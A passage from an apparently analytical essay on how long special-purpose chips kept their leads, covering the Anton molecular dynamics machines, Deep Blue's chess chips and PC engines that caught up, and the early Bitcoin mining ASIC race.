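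Each step of a molecular dynamics simulation starts from the result of the one before, so a thousand computers can't split the steps between them. They can divide up the atoms, but then they have to exchange positions at every step. When Anton 1 was new, a message between computers in an ordinary cluster took microseconds. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (Shaw, Dror and colleagues) reports that a message between Anton's chips took tens of nanoseconds.

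A standard Anton 1 had 512 chips, each with 32 hard-wired pipelines and programmable cores for less regular work. The pipelines calculated the force between two atoms, much as GRAPE calculates the force between two stars, and were over a hundred times as fast at this as an ordinary processor core. But calculating forces between nearby atoms took only 64% of the running time on an ordinary core. If the other 36% had stayed at its old speed, even infinitely fast pipelines would have made the whole simulation only 2.8 times as fast.

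So the team changed the calculation to suit the chip. Electrical forces act across the whole simulation, and programs usually calculate those between nearby atoms pair by pair, then estimate the effect of distant atoms using a mesh, a regular grid of points. Shaw and colleagues extended the "nearby" range from 9 to 13 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), which added many more pairs but let them use a coarser mesh that needed much less work. The change slowed each step on an ordinary core from 88.5 milliseconds to 184.5, but on Anton it cut the time from 39.2 microseconds to 15.4.

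They also found a new way to spread the atoms' electric charges over the mesh. The pipelines could not use the usual formula because they could only calculate functions of the distance between two points. The new formula depends on distance alone, so a pipeline could treat a mesh point as another atom. After these changes, the programmable cores had only 4% of the work left to do, as measured on an ordinary core with the new settings.

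Anton 1 simulated a common test protein in water, 23,558 atoms in all, at 16.4 microseconds a day. That was 35 times as fast as the fastest ordinary cluster, which had managed 0.471 microseconds a day, and more than 160 times as fast as clusters in normal use, which ran at 0.1 microseconds a day or less. The fastest cluster left six of the eight cores in each computer idle to speed up communication, and few laboratories would choose to leave so much hardware unused.

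The team used the machine to simulate a small protein called BPTI for 1,031 microseconds. The longest earlier simulation of a protein in this much detail had lasted 10 microseconds and taken more than three months. At that pace, about 0.1 microseconds a day, the BPTI run would have taken about 28 years.

BPTI was also the subject of the first protein simulation, in 1977, which covered 9.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The longest simulation then doubled in length about every year and a half to reach the 10-microsecond record of 2008. At that pace, Anton 1's 103-fold jump equals roughly ten years of progress. The trend is crude because it rests on two points, but Anton 1 is a strong example of a special-purpose chip producing a discontinuity.

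### Why Anton stayed ahead

Ordinary hardware improved at molecular dynamics much more slowly than GPUs improved in general, which was by 40% a year. At that rate, it would have closed Anton 1's 35-fold lead over the fastest cluster by about 2019. In *Breaking the mold*, Perez, Thompson and colleagues (2024) collected the fastest molecular dynamics simulations since 1964 and found no significant improvement on ordinary hardware after 2010. New supercomputers could simulate far more atoms, but they couldn't compute each time step any faster. Frontier, an American supercomputer with about 75,000 GPU dies, reached its top speed on a small simulation of metal using just one of them.

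| Machine | Year | Simulated | Atoms | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton 1 | 2009 | protein | 24,000 | 76,000 |
| Anton 2 | 2014 | protein | 24,000 | 404,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 2080 GPU | 2020 | biological molecule | 5,000 | 11,400 |
| Anton 3, 64 chips | 2021 | protein | 24,000 | 980,000 |
| Fugaku supercomputer | 2023 | copper | 3.5 million | 6,600 |
| Cerebras WSE-2 | 2024 | tantalum | 200,000 | 1,144,000 |
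| Cerebras WSE-2 | 2024 | tungsten | 133,000 | 503,000 |

Anton 1's speed in the table follows from Shaw and colleagues' figures, and the other speeds come from Perez and colleagues. The cluster that Anton 1 beat ran at about 2,200 steps a second, so ordinary hardware improved by at most 15% a year between 2008 and 2020. At that rate, Anton 1's lead would last about 26 years.

A rival with a large budget could not overcome this limit by spending more. At 980,000 steps a second, Anton 3 completes a step in about a microsecond, hardly longer than an ordinary cluster needs to deliver one message. GRAPE had no such protection, because a simulation of 100,000 stars involves so much arithmetic that a GPU can compute for a long time before it has to communicate.

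The laboratory also kept redesigning its chip, but slowly. *The ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) lists tape-outs in 2007, 2012 and 2020, with the chip growing from 200 million transistors to 31.8 billion over that period. The first Anton 3 chips arrived on 29 September 2020 and were simulating water within nine hours. The next day they simulated a protein faster than Anton 2 could, while running at less than a tenth of their intended clock speed. Between Anton 1 and Anton 3, speed on the test protein grew by about 22% a year, faster than on ordinary hardware, so the gap widened.

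*Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) describes the new machine as more than 100 times as fast as any other available supercomputer. The lead per chip was much smaller. The trade site The Next Platform quotes Adam Butts, who led the physical design, as saying that one Anton 3 chip was around 20 times as fast as an Nvidia A100, a leading GPU of the time. The rest of the lead comes from the connections between chips, because Anton speeds up when many chips work together and GPUs gain little. A single Anton 3 chip was faster than the 512-chip Anton 1 over most of its range and used a fiftieth of the power.

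Few others had a reason to build such a machine. By 2009 the laboratory had built four Antons with 512 chips each. The total of 2,048 chips was far below 15,000, the smallest of Thompson and Spanuth's break-even orders. Shaw, whose wealth The Next Platform put at $7.5 billion, could ignore that calculation and employ a hardware team of almost 40 people for years. MDGRAPE-3, another special-purpose machine and an offshoot of GRAPE, had managed only a one-microsecond simulation by 2007. Nvidia also had little incentive to pursue the record. *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025) describes most molecular dynamics work as many small jobs, repeated many times, and these run well on separate GPUs.

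The laboratory also didn't sell its machines. As of 2021, the only Anton The Next Platform knew of outside the laboratory was an Anton 2 at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, where other researchers could apply for time on it.

### The wafer-scale challenge

The first serious challenge came from a general-purpose chip, the Cerebras WSE-2. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens or hundreds of chips, but Cerebras makes one chip from almost the whole wafer. The WSE-2 is about 21 centimetres across and has 850,000 small programmable cores, each with its own memory. A message takes one clock cycle to reach a neighbouring core.

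Cerebras and three US national laboratories used Cerebras's wafer-scale chip to simulate metals, with one core for each atom. Sandia Lab News (2024), published by one of the laboratories, reported in October 2024 that the simulation ran 457 times as fast as on the top supercomputer. Perez and colleagues then spread the work for each atom over four cores, which made the simulation 63% faster, and reached 1.144 million steps a second. Cerebras (2024) advertised the result as 748 times the speed of Frontier and as a victory over Anton 3.

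The wafer's victory over Anton 3 is debatable. It set its record simulating tantalum, a metal, with each atom interacting with only 14 others. When it simulated tungsten, with 59 interactions per atom, it ran at about half of Anton 3's speed. Metals also lack the long-range electrical forces that take up so much of a protein simulation, although the model used for metals needs an extra round of communication at every step. Perez and colleagues themselves consider a detailed comparison difficult. Steps per second may also not be the best measure. The wafer's steps covered one femtosecond each, so it simulated about 100 microseconds a day. Anton 3's rate would give about 210 microseconds a day with the 2.5-femtosecond steps used on Anton 1. The wafer and the 64 Anton 3 chips draw about the same power, 23 kilowatts.

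Anton was still ahead for proteins in November 2024, 16 years after Anton 1 started running. The wafer could end that lead. Perez and colleagues were already working on other kinds of simulation, and they expect the wafer's connections to be fast enough for the long-range forces in proteins. If they succeed, anyone who can afford a Cerebras machine could simulate proteins at something like Anton's speed without designing a chip.

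### What the speed bought

GRAPE helped to confirm a prediction that the centre of a dense star cluster, after collapsing, can expand and collapse again many times. Theorists had based the prediction on models that treated the stars as a gas or a statistical distribution. In 1996 Junichiro Makino, one of GRAPE's designers, tested it by simulating about 30,000 individual stars, three times as many as a simulation on a Cray published the same year. *Dynamical Processes in Globular Clusters* (McMillan, 2014) says it remains unclear whether real clusters do this.

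Astronomers could also simulate more stars without faster chips by using a treecode, a method invented in 1986 that treats a distant group of stars as a single mass. For *N* stars, the work grows roughly as *N* log *N* instead of *N*². A million stars then require tens of millions of calculations per step instead of a trillion. The shortcut is less accurate, which matters in a crowded cluster, where near-collisions strongly affect how the cluster evolves. GRAPE's main contribution was to make the accurate method, direct summation, practical for such clusters. For galaxies, where near-collisions hardly matter, better software did more than the chip could. Yokota and Barba point out that direct summation produces the most impressive speeds, but a fast algorithm will often produce more science.

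Anton's early results were also new. The BPTI simulation revealed behaviour that does not appear within a few microseconds, and some of it explained earlier experimental data. In a 236-microsecond run, a viral protein called gpW unfolded and refolded. Anton also let researchers find errors in the standard models of atomic forces, which nobody had been able to test over such long periods. Perez and colleagues credit Anton with spectacular successes on the systems it was built for, but consider its effect on molecular dynamics as a whole rather limited, because few people could use it and the hardware was hard to adapt to new methods.

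Shaw's long-term aim was to design drugs. He showed an audience one simulation in which a protein with no visible place for a drug to attach briefly opened one. The Next Platform (2023) reports that his laboratory had six drugs in human trials by that year, two developed on its own and four with Relay Therapeutics. It is hard to tell how much these drugs depended on Anton, because nobody knows how many the same chemists would have found using GPUs. Getting that far also took 15 years, and in that time a hundredfold lead in simulation did not produce anywhere near as large a lead in medicine.

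Researchers without an Anton could often replace one long simulation with thousands of short ones. Folding@home does this with computers lent by volunteers. The method works because folding is largely a matter of waiting for a lucky movement. If a protein takes *τ* microseconds to fold on average, and the chance of folding is the same at every moment, the probability that it folds during a run of *t* microseconds is

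1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)

A protein that takes 100 microseconds on average to fold has about a 1% chance of folding during a one-microsecond simulation, so 10,000 such simulations should produce about 100 folding events. Anton 1 would need to simulate 10,000 microseconds to produce as many, which would take about 20 months at 16.4 microseconds a day. Ten thousand home computers that each simulate 50 nanoseconds a day would finish the one-microsecond runs in 20 days.

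GPUs made this practical at about the same time as Anton 1 appeared. *ACEMD* (2009) describes software that simulated tens of nanoseconds a day on a GPU workstation, and a volunteer network, GPUGRID, that used it to produce thousands of nanosecond-long simulations daily. The network's simulations totaled several microseconds a day, not far short of one Anton's daily output.

The trick fails when the chance of folding changes over time. If a protein must first spend five microseconds passing through intermediate shapes, a one-microsecond run from the beginning will never show it folding. Researchers can start new runs where earlier ones stopped and piece the results together, but they need to know enough about the protein to choose good starting points. Anton users can run one long simulation instead.

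AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence without simulation, using patterns learned from shapes that scientists have already determined by experiment. John Jumper, who led its development, had worked at D. E. Shaw Research in Anton's early days. Anyone who wanted only the final shape no longer needed to simulate the folding, so Anton's speed no longer helped them much. But a predicted shape does not show how the protein moves, and a drug designer looking for a gap that opens for a few microseconds still needs to know that. In 2023 Shaw told the same audience that his laboratory was exploring machine learning, but that the supercomputers were still the most central part of its work.

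## Chess machines and the software that overtook them

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In 2002 a commercial program, Deep Fritz, drew a match with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title. It beat Kramnik in 2006. Deep Fritz examined a few million positions a second, while Deep Blue had examined 100 to 200 million.

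A chess program works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those and so on, then scores the positions it reaches. Programmers call one move by one player a ply. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions, so searching deeper takes a much faster machine or a way to skip most of the moves.

### From Belle to Deep Blue

Belle, built at Bell Laboratories, was an early machine with circuits made for chess. In 1980 it won a playoff for the world computer championship against Chaos, a program that examined only promising moves. *Computer Chess and Search* treats the result as evidence that deeper search can more than make up for a lack of chess knowledge. Hsu (1999) writes in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that Belle became the first machine to play at the level of a national master.

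Feng-hsiung Hsu wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. At Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s he fitted the circuitry that finds legal moves onto a single chip, and he and two colleagues later took the project to IBM. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list the machines that followed:

| Machine | First played | Chess chips | Positions per second |
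|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| ChipTest-m | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue (first version) | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million |
| Deep Blue (second version) | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million |

Speed roughly doubled every year, partly because the chips improved and partly because the team used more of them. The Deep Blue chip took three years to design. The first copies, in September 1995, had faults, and corrected ones arrived only a month before the first match with Kasparov. Deep Blue lost that match 4–2. The team then designed a new version of the chip and more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of its time on how the machine evaluated positions. Deep Blue won the second match 3½–2½.

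### What the chips did

Each chip could search several plies on its own. Its move generator was an 8 × 8 grid of circuits, one for each square of the board. To find a capture, the grid sent signals from the moving side's pieces along every line they attacked and picked out the most valuable enemy piece that a signal reached. It then sent signals back from that piece's square to find the least valuable attacker. The chip therefore tried a pawn taking a queen before a queen taking a pawn. The order matters because one good reply is enough to rule out a bad move, so a program that finds it early can skip the other replies, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning.

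The evaluation circuits recognised about 8,000 features, such as a rook on a column without pawns, and added up their values. A quick estimate took one clock cycle. A full evaluation took 11, but only about 15% of positions needed it. The chip spent about 10 cycles on a position on average. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work. PC programs used far fewer because they evaluated less. Their programmers had to weigh each new feature against the time it took to compute, while extra features did not slow the chip.

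In a typical 12-ply search, 30 ordinary IBM processors handled the first eight plies in software and the chips finished the last four. The software searched less than 1% of the positions but covered two-thirds of the depth, so the team could still change much of the search after the chips were made. Coordinating so many chips wasted much of their capacity. Campbell and colleagues estimate that the full machine ran at 8 to 12% efficiency, so its 480 chips did the work of about 40 to 60.

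### What speed was worth

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference *d* between two players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 200 points higher than their opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 500 points higher about 95%. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500, and Kasparov was rated about 2815 in 1997.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that programs gained 242 rating points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling. The later programs in their 1957 to 2019 sample also had better software, so these figures probably overstate the effect of speed alone. The Deep Blue team had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. *The new chess world champion* (2014) puts the usual estimate at 50 points per doubling in about 2004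 and closer to 30 a decade later.

Faster hardware brings diminishing returns, partly because each extra ply requires searching about six times as many positions, even with good alpha-beta pruning. Doubling the speed therefore adds only about 0.4 of a ply. Extra plies also become less valuable. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes experiments in which Belle played against itself at different depths. It gained about 200 rating points per ply at first, but less beyond the seventh. Draws eventually limit ratings too. If a program can draw one game in ten against any opponent, it scores at least 5%, so no opponent can be rated more than about 510 points above it.

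A hardware fault makes it possible to estimate how many rating points Deep Blue gained from its speed. In early tests the fault slowed a single chip to 7 to 14% of its normal speed, which was about as fast as the best commercial program on a 180-megahertz PC. A chip normally searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so the PC must have searched between 140,000 and 350,000. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in its longer searches against Kasparov, which is 360 to 900 times as many, or 8.5 to 9.8 doublings. If each doubling added 50 to 60 points, Deep Blue's speed gave it an advantage of about 425 to 590 points over the PC.

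Deep Blue's 1997 result corresponds to a rating of about 2875. If its rating had been 500 points lower, at about 2375, it would have played slightly below international master level and had almost no chance against Kasparov.

The chips' chess knowledge also made them stronger. Even at PC speed, the faulty chip won all ten games against two leading commercial programs, and Hsu concludes from this that it was at least 200 points stronger. He doubts that such figures reflect real playing strength, because the chips kept exploiting the same few weaknesses in their opponents.

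### When ordinary computers caught up

If CPUs had continued to improve by 32 to 48% a year and nothing else had changed, a 360- to 900-fold lead would have lasted 15 to 25 years. Ordinary computers matched Deep Blue's results much sooner. The next table uses Regan's ratings, which are based on how closely the moves played agree with those chosen by Rybka 3, a strong later program. The ranges cover two standard errors.

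| Year | Machine | Opponent | Machine's score | Rating of machine's moves | Rating of opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3½ out of 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 8 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3 out of 6 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½ out of 6 | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |
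| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 6 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz (on a phone) | tournament field | 9½ out of 10 | 2905 ± 165 | 2250 ± 265 |

Deep Blue's lead lasted about five years if a draw with Kasparov's successor counts as matching it, and about nine if only a win counts. Rating lists support the longer estimate. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list first passed the best human rating in 2006.

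Both dates are uncertain because the 1997 machine played only six games, all against Kasparov. He also seems to have played badly, since his moves rate more than 200 points below his usual level. Deep Blue's true strength could have been anywhere from about 2660 to 3040. If it was near 2660, a commercial program had probably matched it by 2000, when Deep Junior held its own in a grandmaster tournament at Dortmund, but if it was near 3040, PCs may not have caught up until after 2006. More games would have narrowed the range, but IBM refused Kasparov's demand for a rematch and retired the machine, according to *Deep Blue*, a profile on chessgames.com. The company had already gained publicity worth far more than the project cost, in the view of *Computer Chess*, a Universität Siegen page by a member of the team behind Hydra.

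### Faster processors or better search

PCs caught up with Deep Blue without coming close to its speed. Rubery (2024), in *Mark Rubery Chess*, puts Deep Fritz at a few million positions a second. Coding Horror's *Chess*, a programmer's blog post, reports 4.45 million on a home PC with an Intel Core 2 Duo, which launched in 2006. That is 13 to 32 times the speed of the 1997 PC, but Deep Blue averaged 28 times as fast in the match.

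If Deep Fritz in 2006 was as strong as Deep Blue, better software must have made up for that 28-fold difference, which is nearly five doublings. Faster processors supplied the other four or five doublings. Hardware and software therefore each contributed about half of the catch-up, but this estimate is rough because programs count positions differently and do different amounts of work on each.

Much of the software gain came from skipping more moves. Null-move pruning lets a player who is far ahead pass a turn. If the opponent still can't recover, the program stops searching that line. Late move reduction searches the less promising moves less deeply. Regan credits such methods with reducing how much each extra ply multiplies the number of positions searched, from a factor of about six to less than two. At a factor of six, searching 12 plies requires about 2 billion positions (6¹²), while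 at a factor of two, searching 30 plies requires only about 1 billion (2³⁰). The deeper search is less thorough and sometimes misses a good move, but it wins far more games than it loses.

The Deep Blue team knew about null-move pruning but left it out of the chips because they saw too little evidence for it. By 2001, Campbell and colleagues thought pruning might have significantly improved the search. PC programmers could add it just by changing their code. The Deep Blue team had designed its chip to work with an external FPGA that could have added pruning, but ran out of time to use one.

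General-purpose processors also happened to become better suited to chess. A chessboard has 64 squares, so a 64-bit processor can store the positions of all the white pawns, for instance, as a single number with one bit per square. It can work out many moves in a few instructions. The need to work out moves quickly had once been a good reason to build a special chip.

Several experiments separate the effects of software and hardware by running new programs on old machines, or the reverse. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) limited Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, to the number of positions that older computers could have searched. Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level when limited to the speed of a 486 PC from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. The test allowed a gigabyte of memory, which almost no such machine had, but memory makes little difference to Stockfish's strength.

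In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) ran the 2014 program Komodo 8 on a phone against the 2006 program Deep Shredder 10 on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won 5–1, though six games is a very small sample. Silver measured the speed difference by running Komodo on both machines, so Shredder's real advantage was smaller than 50-fold if it made poor use of the desktop's newer processor.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) has more games and a clearer result. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version, while good home processors had become about eight times faster. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. The paper's own estimate of hardware's share is 30 to 50%, but it compares the gain from faster processors with the gap between the two programs on equal hardware, rather than with the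 total improvement, which is the sum of the two. The games were also very fast, and the split might differ at tournament speed.

Thompson and colleagues seem to disagree, since computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess strength in their data. But computers and software improved together over those six decades, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other in a statistical comparison. Experiments that change only the program or only the computer's speed are better evidence.

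### Hydra

Hydra, a later chess machine with sponsors in Abu Dhabi, used reconfigurable FPGAs instead of ASICs. Ordinary processors ran the upper part of the search, while FPGA cards handled the last three plies and all the evaluation, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Universität Siegen puts its useful speed at 85 million positions a second. Its 32 processors together did the work of 17, a much higher efficiency than Deep Blue's.

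In 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading grandmasters, 5½–½. Its advantage over commercial software was much smaller. ChessBase's *Hydra unbeatable in Abu Dhabi* reports that it beat the PC program Shredder 5½–2½. That score corresponds to a lead of about 140 rating points, or two to three doublings of speed. Hydra played its last game in June 2006, and its sponsors later ended the project. By 2009 a phone was playing at grandmaster level.

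### Whether Deep Blue was a sudden jump

*Historic trends in chess AI*, part of a search for sudden jumps in many technologies by the research group AI Impacts, finds no jump of ten or more years' worth of progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump was four years' worth in 2008, when the Swedish list introduced a much stronger program and faster computers at about the same time. But the list ranks programs on standard hardware and doesn't include Deep Blue, so it can't show whether Deep Blue was a discontinuity.

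A comparison with earlier chess machines suggests that Deep Blue was not a sudden leap. Deep Thought had a rating of 2552 in about 1988, and Deep Blue performed at about 2875 nine years later. That gain of 36 points a year is almost the same as the long-run average of 38 that Thompson and colleagues found. Regan also cites a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that places Deep Blue well below the trend of earlier machines.

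Deep Blue was far ahead of PCs. Its speed was worth 425 to 590 points, or 11 to 16 years of progress at 38 points a year. But the lead wasn't sudden, because custom machines had been building it up since Belle.

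## Cryptocurrency mining chips and how fast rivals copied them

Chess programs caught up with Deep Blue partly by examining fewer positions. Bitcoin miners have almost no such shortcuts, because the currency's rules fix the calculation that earns them money. The first ASICs for that calculation began running in January 2013 and used about a twentieth of the energy of a GPU. A leading GPU of 2020 still could not match them. Rivals could match them with their own ASICs, and a second company had some running about two weeks after the first.

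### How mining measures a lead

Bitcoin records payments in a public list, in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner takes a summary of it, attaches an arbitrary number and runs the combination through the function SHA-256 twice. The output, called a hash, is in effect a random number. If it falls below a target, the miner wins newly created bitcoins. Otherwise the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. In a history of mining hardware, Taylor (2017) explains that the target changes every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, so that someone wins roughly every ten minutes however fast the machines become.

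In 2013 each block paid 25 bitcoins, so all the miners together earned about 3,600 a day:

expected bitcoins a day = 3,600 × (miner's hashes per second / all miners' hashes per second)

IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Biggest Bitcoin Mines Are in China* compares mining to a raffle, in which your chances depend on your share of the tickets. A miner with a quarter of the network's computation could expect 900 bitcoins a day. If every miner switched to machines that were twice as fast, their shares would stay the same and nobody would earn any more.

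Anyone can estimate the total, too. The difficulty *D*, a public number, sets how many attempts a block takes on average, and

all miners' hashes per second ≈ *D* × 2³² / 600

In February 2017 Bitcoin's mining difficulty was 441 billion, which implies about 3.2 billion billion hashes a second. It is harder to tell who is doing the hashing, partly because many miners join pools, which combine their members' computation and split the rewards. A pool's share therefore doesn't belong to one owner. Chance also makes a miner's share harder to estimate. A miner with 15% of the computation finds about 150 blocks a week, but the number often varies by a dozen through chance alone.

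### From CPUs to ASICs in four years

| Hardware | Public mining began | Joules per billion hashes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | January 2009 | 4,000 | |
| GPU | September 2010 | 210 | 19× |
| FPGA | June 2011 | 50 | 4× |
| ASIC | January 2013 | 9.4 | 5× |

The dates come from Taylor. The first three energy figures come from *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013). The last, for a machine from the company Avalon, comes from *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020). The CPU figure is especially rough, since that paper lists a low-power CPU that needs only 877 joules.

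GPUs suit mining because each attempt is independent of the others. FPGA miners laid out the 64 rounds of SHA-256 as a pipeline, much like GRAPE's, with a new attempt entering on every clock cycle. They used as little as a fifth of the energy of GPUs but cost more to buy for the same speed. The energy savings took a year or two to cover the higher price, and ASICs arrived before many owners had reached that point.

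The first ASICs also had a large lead in price-performance. A $450 AMD GPU did 0.675 billion hashes a second, or $667 per billion hashes a second. The first Avalon machines did 66 billion for $1,299, or about $20 per billion, 34 times better. Avalon priced later machines in bitcoins, and the currency's rise pushed the dollar price to $5,500 by 25 March 2013. That cut the lead over GPUs to about eightfold, with Avalon keeping most of the benefit.

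Ordinary hardware never caught up with ASICs in energy efficiency. GPUs in general improved by 40% a year, which would have closed a 22-fold gap in about nine years. But *Crypto Capex Carbon* gives figures for Nvidia's RTX 3090, a 2020 GPU, that work out at 91 joules per billion hashes, ten times as much as the Avalon machine of 2013. The best ASICs in 2020 used 0.03 joules per billion hashes.

### The race to ship

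Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that already sold FPGA miners, began taking orders for ASIC machines in June 2012. At the advertised prices, the machines would earn 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as GPUs. The offer alerted competitors about seven months before anyone had a working machine. In early July, three Chinese founders started ASICMiner, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier and gaining control of Bitcoin. They raised about $160,000 by selling shares online. Avalon, whose founder had designed a popular FPGA board, paid for its chip by selling 300 machines in advance.

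Early Bitcoin mining chips cost little to design because they were simple and used old manufacturing processes. The blogger mrb, in *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*, puts Avalon's design costs at $200,000 to $300,000. Taylor (2013), in *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon*, describes how early users organised and financed the industry themselves and produced machines far better at mining than anything Intel or Nvidia sold.

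Butterfly Labs chose a more advanced process than its rivals, Avalon and ASICMiner, and planned to ship in November 2012. Its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign all its machines, and deliveries began only around June 2013. Avalon delivered its first machine on 30 January 2013, and the machine paid for itself in nine days. Avalon's lead in efficiency lasted about two weeks, because by 14 February ASICMiner was running 2 trillion hashes a second on chips that used slightly less energy per hash.

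ASICMiner came closer than Avalon to a lead for one actor, because it kept most of its early chips and mined with them. The estimates of its share come from several sources:

| Date in 2013 | ASICMiner's share | All miners (trillion hashes a second) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 7% | 25 | Bitcoin Magazine |
| Late June | 25% | 150 | Bitcoin Magazine |
| 3 July | 15% | 193 | Aahzmundus |
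| 10 July | 19% | 206 | Aahzmundus |
| 17 July | 13% | 231 | Aahzmundus |

The February share is based on a test run reported in Bitcoin Magazine's *ASICMiner Starts Hashing* (2013), and the June figures come from the same magazine's *BTCGuild Starts Selling ASICMiner USBs, Sells Out in 40 Minutes* (2013). The July totals are calculated from the shares and speeds in Aahzmundus's investor newsletter, *ASICMINER Weekly Write-Up* (2013). Later that summer, CoinDesk's *ASIC bitcoin miner arms race* put the share at about 9%.

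The peak may have been higher than 25%. *The Rise of Mining Circle (Part 2)*, a tutorial from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, puts it at about 40% but gives no source. In *we can all relax now* (November 2013), the Bitcoin developer Todd recalled a peak high enough for an attack that seems to have needed about 30%.

By late June ASICMiner was computing about 37 trillion hashes a second, more than all miners combined in February. If it had switched on that much hardware in February and nobody else had owned ASICs, it would have held 60% of the network's hash rate. But it could not build its data centre that quickly, and it eventually sold chips it had no room to run. Meanwhile, Avalon's customers were switching on their own machines.

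A miner with more than half of the network's computing power can undo payments and reject everyone else's blocks, according to Bitcoin Magazine. Even a smaller share can be dangerous. When Carvalho (2013), in *A mining pool at 46%*, asked other developers about the risk, one replied that a miner with 40% could reverse a payment already six blocks deep about half the time. If the highest estimate of ASICMiner's share is right, the company may have been able to reverse payments for a while. It had little reason to do so, because an attack would probably have destroyed the value of the bitcoins it was earning.

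### Shrinking gains

Better ASICs followed within months. Bitfury's chip appeared in mid-2013 and needed only 0.8 joules per billion hashes, about a ninth as much as ASICMiner's. Zeptobars' *Bitfury* (2013) reports that it was the first ASIC its designer had made. KnCMiner, HashFast and CoinTerra then released chips with much smaller transistors, 28 nanometres against Bitfury's 55, but these used more than 1.1 joules, so good design could make up for older manufacturing. In the lists by Song and Aste and in mrb's *Electricity consumption of Bitcoin*, the first rival chip to beat 0.8 joules is Spondoolies' RockerBox of May 2014, so Bitfury's lead in efficiency lasted perhaps ten months.

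The next table shows how progress slowed. It uses Song and Aste's figures for machines or chips at their most efficient settings. The last column gives the average time it took for energy per hash to halve since the row above.

| ASIC | Released | Joules per billion hashes | Months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon | January 2013 | 9.4 | |
| KnCMiner Jupiter | October 2013 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Bitfury BF864C55 | March 2014 | 0.50 | 3 |
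| ASICMiner BE300 | September 2014 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9 | June 2016 | 0.098 | 22 |
| Bitmain Antminer S17 | April 2019 | 0.036 | 24 |
| Bitmain Antminer S19 Pro | March 2020 | 0.030 | 44 |

The early gains came fast because the first companies started with transistors several generations old. Each new design could move to a better process that foundries already offered. Mining chips reached the most advanced process, then 16 nanometres, by mid-2015. After that, their designers had to wait for foundries to develop better processes, like everyone else. This fits Fuchs and Wentzlaff's finding that better transistors account for most of the progress in mining chips. Bitmain (2019) reported that its second chip on the same 7-nanometre process improved power efficiency by 28.6%.

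### Why Bitmain won

The Chinese company Bitmain started in 2013, when the first ASICs were already running. CoinDesk reports that its co-founder Wu Jihan had invested in ASICMiner's share sale. The software developer David Vorick, quoted in *From Sia* (Gerard, 2018), claimed that by June 2017 one company, evidently Bitmain, was making 80% of all Bitcoin mining chips. In the first half of 2018, three pools held more than half of Bitcoin's computation, and Bitmain owned the two largest, according to *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (Romiti, 2019).

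Bitmain's chips were not always more efficient than its rivals'. By mrb's figures, its main chip of 2015 used 0.25 joules per billion hashes, while a Bitfury chip released earlier that year used 0.20. Bitmain's 2016 chip, in the Antminer S9, used 0.10, which put the company ahead of most competitors and slowed sales of a chip by its rival Canaan. Bitfury responded four months later with a chip that used between 0.06 and 0.13, depending on its settings.

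KnCMiner shows more clearly how little a good design could be worth by itself. In June 2015 it began using a chip called Solar in its own data centres, and mrb puts the chip's energy use at 0.07 joules per gigahash. A year later, Bitmain still had no chip as efficient. KnCMiner nevertheless declared bankruptcy in May 2016.

Arriving early with many machines often mattered more. If the network's computation doubles every *D* days, a machine's daily income in bitcoins halves every *D* days. An owner who starts *d* days late misses this fraction of what the machine could have earned over its life:

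fraction missed = 1 − 2^(−*d*/*D*)

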